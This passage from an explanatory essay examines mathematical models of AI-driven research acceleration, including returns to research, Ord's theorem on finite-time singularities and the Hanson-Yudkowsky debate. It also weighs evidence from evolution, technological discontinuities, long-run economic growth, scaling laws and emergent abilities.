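dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the first equation again, with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β.

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next. Computing power affects k but not p, so in this model a larger data centre speeds up progress without changing whether it accelerates.

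Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up two feedback loops. Existing technology affects further progress directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and by supplying AI labour, which adds λ, for a total of p. Fixing C leaves out other loops, such as economic output paying for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include that loop, as well as links between several fields of research, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They find that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns.

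### Returns to research and the growth exponent

The returns to research, r, are easier to estimate than p because researchers can use data from the period when people did the work. Suppose L has been doubling at regular intervals while efficiency has grown by a steady percentage. The difficulty of further progress, A^β, must then have risen exactly as fast as the effect of research, L^λ. Each doubling of L multiplies L^λ by 2^λ. For A^β to rise by the same factor, A must double λ/β times. Cumulative research input doubles at the same intervals as L, so

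r = λ/β.

This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when p exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a way to test this by comparing the past growth of algorithm quality with the growth of the research inputs behind it. If efficiency doubled every year while research input doubled every two years, r would be 2, and the loop would accelerate once AI took over the research. This inference assumes that λ and β would stay the same after AI took over.

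Forethought illustrates the threshold with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher writes two papers, which doubles efficiency, so the same hardware now runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in 1.5 months. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes 25% less time, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity after eight months. Nobody duplicates work here, so λ is 1, while β is about 0.58 and r about 1.7. The threshold is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, so that every doubling takes the same time.

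Forethought uses the letter r for the returns to research, λ/β, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the growth exponent, here called p. The two numbers are always on the same side of 1 but usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns to research are 2 and the growth exponent is 1.3, so each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last. Someone who mistook the 2 for a growth exponent would expect each doubling to take half as long as the last.

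### What crossing the threshold looks like

The table compares three values of β, one below the threshold, one at it and one above it. In each case, the first doubling takes 12 months and λ = 0.6.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.7 (r = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | 7% shorter | None | 7% longer |
| Time for the first three doublings | 34 months | 36 months | 39 months |
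| Length of the tenth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 90 months | 120 months | 167 months |

After three doublings, the accelerating case is only about five months ahead of the slowing one, a gap that noisy data could easily hide. Crossing r = 1 causes no sudden change. The accelerating case would reach infinity only after about 15 years, and its first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take seven and a half years.

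An estimate of r can show which side of the threshold AI research is on, but how quickly progress accelerates also depends on λ. If r is 1.2 and no effort is duplicated, so that λ is 1 and β is about 0.83, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and ten take about 75 months.

A larger workforce can also speed up progress suddenly. With λ = 0.6, a developer that suddenly had ten times as much research labour would make progress four times as fast, whether or not progress then accelerated. Forethought expects this kind of jump when AI systems first become able to do all the research, because a developer could run so many of them. It roughly guessed that efficiency might start doubling every month or two, compared with about every six months at the time of writing.

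Fast progress below the threshold could matter a great deal. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling after that takes 35% longer than the one before, but the first five take about 300 days in total and produce a gain of about thirtyfold. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the yearly progress of leading systems in 2025, which also came from growth in hardware and spending.

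### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the power-law equation, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at some date. Toby Ord's August 2026 analysis shows that this follows from the choice of a power law. A more general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. The time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times, or

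t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If the sum is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. If it is infinite, the curve never gets there, however steep it becomes.

Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A.

If A grows at a rate of A log A, its percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. But A always takes the same time to square. If A starts at 10 and squares every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has 1,025 digits, but it never reaches infinity in a finite number of years. If the growth rate is A(log A)² instead, each squaring takes half as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

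Such growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's discoveries. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. The range of functions between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow, and even a little duplicated effort or extra difficulty could move progress outside it.

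In this example, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, which equals p in a power law, is 1 + 1/log A, using natural logarithms. It is about 1.14 at A = 1,000 and about 1.07 at a million. Because it is always above 1, this growth meets the condition that Cunningham and colleagues set for self-sustaining acceleration. But it never becomes an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. An analyst who measured an elasticity of 1.07 and assumed a power law would wrongly predict a date for such an explosion.

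### Progress in generations

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a feedback loop takes time to go round. When a microphone picks up its own sound from a speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room. The steps in AI research are usually far longer. An equation for progress in generations is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

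where Aₙ is the capability after n trips round the loop. No choice of f makes this infinite after a finite number of generations, since each one adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time from the same start. If a generation takes one unit, the version in steps has only reached 2 by then.

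To reach infinity by a certain date, a process must therefore complete infinitely many generations before it. Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the time that generation n takes. Capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total.
- Capability grows without bound as the number of generations increases.

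Both conditions are necessary. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many generations cannot exceed it. When both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the total time has elapsed.

For progress to become infinite in a finite time, the generation times must add up to a finite total, as they do if each is half the one before. It isn't enough for them to approach zero. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year and the nth 1/n of a year, the total grows without limit. After ten years, such a process has completed about 12,000 generations and still has infinitely many to go. The gain from each generation can be small, and can even shrink, provided that the gains add up to infinity.

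A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't prove that an asymptote is coming. If each generation in the series that begins 1, 2, 6, 42 takes a year, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first generation, 7.6 in the second and 4.3 in the third. It falls towards zero, but there is no asymptote because the generation time never changes.

Whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time is a poor guide to how fast it grows over any period that people could plan for. Ord compares two extreme processes. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has an asymptote, reaching infinity after about a century. But if both start at 1, the first produces a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second is still at about 70 after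 fifty years.

### Solomonoff's halving intervals

Ord illustrates the theorem with a model based on Solomonoff's essay. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve in two years. Let N be the size of the combined research community, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then, with letters changed to avoid confusion with those above,

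dN/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173N

The first equation describes how money buys researchers, and the second how researchers make computing cheaper. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years when N is 1. Each quantity speeds up the other, and N reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R.

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and Solomonoff calculated that capacity would become infinite after 4.62 years. The wait is 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes it less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down, and forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. The steady fall in costs had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum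 tubes to integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure that more would follow.

In Ord's simplified version, the AI researchers run on the chips they design, so chips that are twice as fast let them think twice as fast. If the first generation takes two years to double the speed and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the generation times add up to four years. Speed has no upper limit in this version, so both conditions of the theorem hold.

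In Solomonoff's equations, cheaper computing increases the number of researchers, whereas in Ord's version it makes them faster. More researchers can improve each generation of chips, but the theorem rules out an asymptote unless they also shorten the generations. Faster thinking shortens the design work, but factories still need time to produce the chips. Ord accepts that this production time, along with the growing labour and capital that chip progress has required, makes the model impractical.

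Software has a similar problem, because training a leading model can take months. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, they could train three times as fast and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Repeating this indefinitely could bring training times towards zero. Ord thinks it much more likely that each loop has some minimum duration.

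A minimum time per generation changes the outcome gradually. Suppose each generation raises capability by 50%, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, capability reaches infinity after 120 months. With a minimum of one month, growth is the same for the first 24 generations, which take about 110 months and raise capability about 17,000-fold. It then becomes exponential at 50% a month, and by month 120 capability is about 650,000 times its starting level.

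### What the equations leave out

Gains in efficiency differ from gains in intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That figure doesn't cover abilities that GPT-2 never had. Ord treats the model with L = CA as a rough lower bound, since AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors smarter. But efficiency could also rise faster than useful ability, because even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels at tasks where no program can check the quality of an answer.

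Forethought tries to include such improvements by counting a change as a doubling of efficiency if it raises AI's research output by as much as a doubling would. This keeps the equation usable, but the difficulty is now in measuring research output.

The exponents may also change over time. Forethought defends a constant r partly by analogy with manufacturing, where costs often fall by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held over several orders of magnitude for transistors and solar panels. The analogy is loose because making solar panels differs from doing research, and Forethought concedes that a different relationship could overturn its analysis. It also expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what software can do on fixed hardware.

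Even a slow change in the exponents can end an acceleration. In the example with λ = 0.6, suppose β starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 with each doubling. The doubling time falls from 12 months to just under 10 by the sixth doubling, then begins to rise. Someone who measured r during the first few doublings would find it above 1, but would be wrong to predict a singularity from it.

Every real process also meets a ceiling, which a power law cannot produce by itself. Even with p = −1, where each doubling takes four times as long as the last, A passes every finite level if given enough time. To include a ceiling K, modellers add a term that is negligible at first and later stops growth. For exponential growth, the result is

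dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

which produces an S-shaped curve. A similar correction works for faster growth. The ceiling may come from the laws of physics, but it could be much lower if it reflects the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

Ord combines these limits into a plausible sequence. Progress begins at the exponential pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. It settles into a faster exponential once that time stops falling, then levels off near the ceiling. Early measurements give very little information about where the ceiling is. In the equation for the S-shaped curve, when capability has reached 1% of the ceiling, K, the percentage growth rate is still 99% of what it would be with no ceiling.

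## Evidence from evolution, population and the history of technology

The growth equations don't determine how fast research gets harder or how much each gain adds to the effort behind the next. History offers some evidence on both. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that history in blog posts, which Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for very fast self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected AI to raise the growth rate of the whole economy, with many firms and systems contributing.

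### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013) set out the case more fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper's central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment. A mind works to acquire a larger brain, a faster one or better algorithms, and can use the extra thinking this allows to make further improvements. Growth depends on how much extra thinking each improvement makes possible and how soon.

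Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same ratio on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that has to wait for new chip factories resembles the slow reactor, and one that rewrites its own code is closer to the fast one. Yudkowsky also compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. With the returns reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year.

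### What human brains show about returns

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, appeared roughly four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. The second interval was no longer than the first, though it should have been much longer if each improvement in brains had taken ten times as much selection as the one before.

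The gain also did not require an enormous increase in hardware. The neuron counts below are approximate, and those for apes are partly estimates. They are based on the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 6 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | 9 billion |
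| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |

Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have about three times as many neurons. This is evidence against the view that every modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in intelligence to better algorithms. He argues that evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when a larger one is useful, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus* had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much faster. This is an inference, since nobody can compare the algorithms directly, and Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts are consistent with the human brain being an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

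A second argument is based on the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor the energy saving and the brain would shrink. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper, people may spend more on it in total.

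Yudkowsky accepts that evidence from human evolution shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that selection for brain size has not been strong in recent times. Selection for intelligence probably also grew stronger over time, so progress could have stayed steady even if further gains became harder. Moore's law similarly held because the chip industry kept spending more.

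Yudkowsky extends the argument from fossils to an intelligence explosion by imagining that the mind itself replaces natural selection as the source of improvement. Suppose that every step in intelligence takes the same amount of design work, and that natural selection completes one step in a million years. If a mind starts with the same design power and each step adds 10% to it, the steps take 1 million years, then 0.91 million, then 0.83 million, and infinitely many fit into 11 million years. A mind that starts with a thousandth of that power needs a billion years for the first step. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving system either to get stuck or to break through, with only a narrow range in between. But the fossils are evidence only about the amount of work per step. They can't support the 10% figure, which is a form of the proportionality thesis, because no hominid redesigned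 its own brain.

### Brains or culture

Hanson replies that culture mattered most. In his view, the decisive change was that people could copy one another's discoveries, so knowledge accumulated over many lifetimes. A single human without that knowledge would not reach the Moon either.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that the more of the human advantage comes from numbers, language and writing, the less of it can come from better brains. Language may also be a threshold that a species crosses only once. A thousand people who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while raising that share to 99% might add much less. In that case, AI systems with better brains than ours would not repeat the leap from ape to human. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely over the threshold, and that AI systems could transfer whole skills to one another and run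 thousands of copies of their best thinker. He adds that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing, which is odd if the main gain was already in the past. He concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

If Hanson is right, the human record is poor evidence that a slightly better brain produces a far better designer. AI progress could still be fast, because systems that share everything they learn would have a very strong form of culture from the start.

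Hanson also used Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, as a test case. Engelbart's team used its own tools to build better tools, which looked like an ideal feedback loop. In 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a comment, Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and human brains partly to how quickly output becomes an input to the next round. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers while they were at their desks, but it didn't change their brains.

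### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano has a different explanation for the gap between chimpanzees and people. Natural selection hardly favored chimpanzees that were better at technology, science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would make them much better at all three might not have been made yet. Once such abilities began to help our ancestors reproduce, selection favored them and they improved fast. Similarly, a manufacturer that has never tried to make its product lighter can often remove a lot of weight in a year, while a rival that has been trying for decades cannot. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and usefulness to rise more evenly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes the passage at length and questions it, calls this the changing selection pressures argument.

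This is a good explanation of why the human case could be unusual, but it is reassuring only to the extent that developers are aiming at the right thing. They can aim only at what they measure, so an easy improvement in an ability that matters a great deal for research could go unnoticed for years if their tests barely cover that ability. The human case also shows that, for at least one kind of brain, a fairly small change led to a very wide range of new abilities. Christiano's argument makes it less likely that a similar change will still be undiscovered when AI nears human level, but does not rule it out.

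A later version of the evolutionary argument is that evolution built brains that learn far faster than evolution does, and AI training will likewise produce something that gains abilities far faster than training can add them. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the comparison because animals inherit their parents' genes but almost nothing their parents learned, so each generation had to start again until culture allowed knowledge to be passed on. AI training doesn't have this limitation, because what a model learns is stored in its weights, which developers can copy.

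### Jumps in the history of technology

Evolution has produced only one species that builds computers, but the history of technology offers many cases to compare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions to find cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. At each new data point, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the progress had come. In their example, a measure stands at 600, has been rising by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

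A lead of ten years counted as a moderate discontinuity and a lead of a hundred as a large one. The researchers called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 large ones. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

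The most famous case is nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Another case is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858. Until then, the fastest message between New York and London went by ship and took over a week. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For a message of 140 characters, that was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. The cable worked for about a month, and Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

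As with the telegraph, the size of the nuclear jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence is weak. A comment on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to dismissing the jump with such measures, because what mattered was that physics allows a bomb about a million times as energy-dense as chemical explosives. The first bombs clearly caused a leap in the damage one aircraft could do, but they may not have caused one in the cost of destroying a city.

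How sudden a jump looks also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and came around 400 years early on a linear or exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* came only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and by Grace's account nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

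Some sudden jumps come from smooth trends. Early aircraft improved steadily in speed and range, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. AI research could follow the same pattern if a system needs a set of skills before it can work without people. Each skill might improve steadily, but the system could work alone only once the last skill reached the required level, so the change would appear sudden.

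Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of data in each trend, but accounted for 14% of total progress in an average trend. Because the researchers picked promising cases, these figures are at best loose upper bounds for technology in general. The yearly rate is also hard to apply to the present, since some of the data go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800. Grace also noticed that 15 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old pace.

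Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that no argument has convinced it that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where the rate is extremely low, though it considers the question open.

### Did Go programs break the trend?

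The study did not include Go, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list in which AI Impacts had named it as a particularly important case to check, after adjusting for hardware. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Some experts had expected this to take another decade. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

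Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued just before the match with Lee Sedol that AlphaGo's jump in ability was smaller than it looked. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, far more than any other Go program on record. With a single graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. Extra hardware alone raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which took it from amateur to professional level. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival program at Facebook had one or two. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which was off by about one year.

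These adjustments show that AlphaGo's algorithms were a smaller advance than its results. But DeepMind's decision to spend so much more was part of the surprise for anyone trying to predict when a program would beat a champion. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a general complaint from Yudkowsky that fits this case. He says progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

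In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without human games. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this against Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights across a large community. He argued that the new program was much simpler than that view suggests, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of the rest through its special chips, its expertise or both. The program had also overtaken centuries of accumulated human skill within days.

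The result shows that accumulated human knowledge can be easy to surpass. But Go has exact rules and an automatic score, so a program can generate as much practice as its computing power allows. One simple program for one game is also weak evidence about how many parts a broadly capable system needs. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaGo Zero designed its successor, so they are much more relevant to sudden gains than to compounding.

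### Long-run growth

Human population is the longest record of compounding. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a simple mechanism. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population, N. For most of history, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones, so population rose with technology. Together, these assumptions give

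dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation with p = 2, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Kremer's data, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and more than 5 billion in 1990, and the percentage growth rate rose roughly in line with population until the 1960s.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions, which presumably had larger early populations, had more advanced technology. The combined landmass of Eurasia and Africa ranked first, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The pattern fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in the plants and animals available for farming.

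World output shows a similar acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth* lists its doublings since AD 0, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong stitched together.

| Year in which the doubling ended | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Over the first eight doublings of output, each took on average about 45% less time than the one before, which corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.9. Extended from 1975, that pattern reaches infinite output by about 1993. The next doubling actually took longer than the one before it, and the one after that took more than 20 years.

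*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fitted an accelerating curve to economic output since 10,000 BC, with random shocks whose effects carry forward. The median date at which output reached infinity in the fitted model was 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts. A common explanation for the slowdown is that richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to proportionately more people with ideas. AI could restore that link if output can fund artificial researchers. The history supports this possibility only by showing that the link once existed.

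The data are a serious weakness, because figures for ancient populations are largely guesswork, and figures for ancient output are mostly those guesses multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data provide little support for a smooth acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Hanson had earlier fitted the record with a few periods of steady exponential growth, under hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times as fast as the one before. A smooth hyperbola would be evidence of a feedback loop operating throughout history, whereas separate periods suggest long stretches of steady growth with rare changes of pace, whose timing nobody could predict from the curve.

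Christiano expects growth to speed up smoothly enough that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched the historical record for cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo does not count this as a true exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also declined between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery.

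### The forecast of infinite population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years with the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The bracket reaches zero on the date in the title, so population becomes infinite. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites the forecast as a warning that fast growth often levels off. The table compares the formula with later estimates of the actual population.

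| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The forecast did well for thirty years, and where it erred, it was too low. In 1990 world population was within 6% of the formula, but the growth rate had been falling since the 1960s and was about 1.7% a year, whereas the formula implied 2.7%. Checking the growth rate would have exposed the problem long before checking the total did. It would not have explained the problem, though, because the formula contained nothing about why people have children. For 2026, when the formula reaches infinity, the United Nations projected a population of about 8.3 billion.

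## Training experiments on smooth and sudden gains

Researchers can rerun a neural network's training with one input changed, which nobody can do with the history of explosives or population. They train a family of models that share a design and differ only in size, amount of training text or computing power. Then they compare the models on new text or test questions and look for a formula that would have predicted the larger models' performance from that of the smaller ones.

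### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and learned from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When they divided the computing power C in the best way they knew, the pretraining loss L followed

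L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. The trends covered more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending at the upper end. The shape of the network mattered little. Models of equal size but very different proportions differed in loss by only a few per cent.

This formula has no floor, although nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with one:

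L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second and third terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited training data, respectively. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the same letters in the growth equations.

The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that its exponent is small in many experiments with language models, so large increases in computing power bring only modest reductions. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

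A scaling law can hold over many orders of magnitude for one way of training while researchers overlook a better way, and with it a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, by a little over three times each. The earlier experiments had used one training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on a wide range of tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had used the same amount of computing power to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

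The law also appears only if researchers choose the training settings well, such as how strongly each example changes the network. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) searched over such settings for models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters. They could see no law when they used the best of four combinations at each size, but got an accurate one with the best of 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, at least to those the researchers varied. The share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

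*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula closely describes the data it was fitted to, but its predictions for larger models become less accurate as the gap in computing power between those models and the fitted ones widens.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers cannot tell from a falling loss what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. It calls an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating smaller models' scores.

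One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

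Experts can misjudge such an ability, as the Word in Context test of word meanings shows. GPT-3 could not beat chance at any size when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be why. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and roughly ten times as much computing power.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ.

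| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A model that improves from 80% to 99% accuracy per step goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding on a 20-step answer. If each correct step earned credit, the model's score would rise modestly and steadily.

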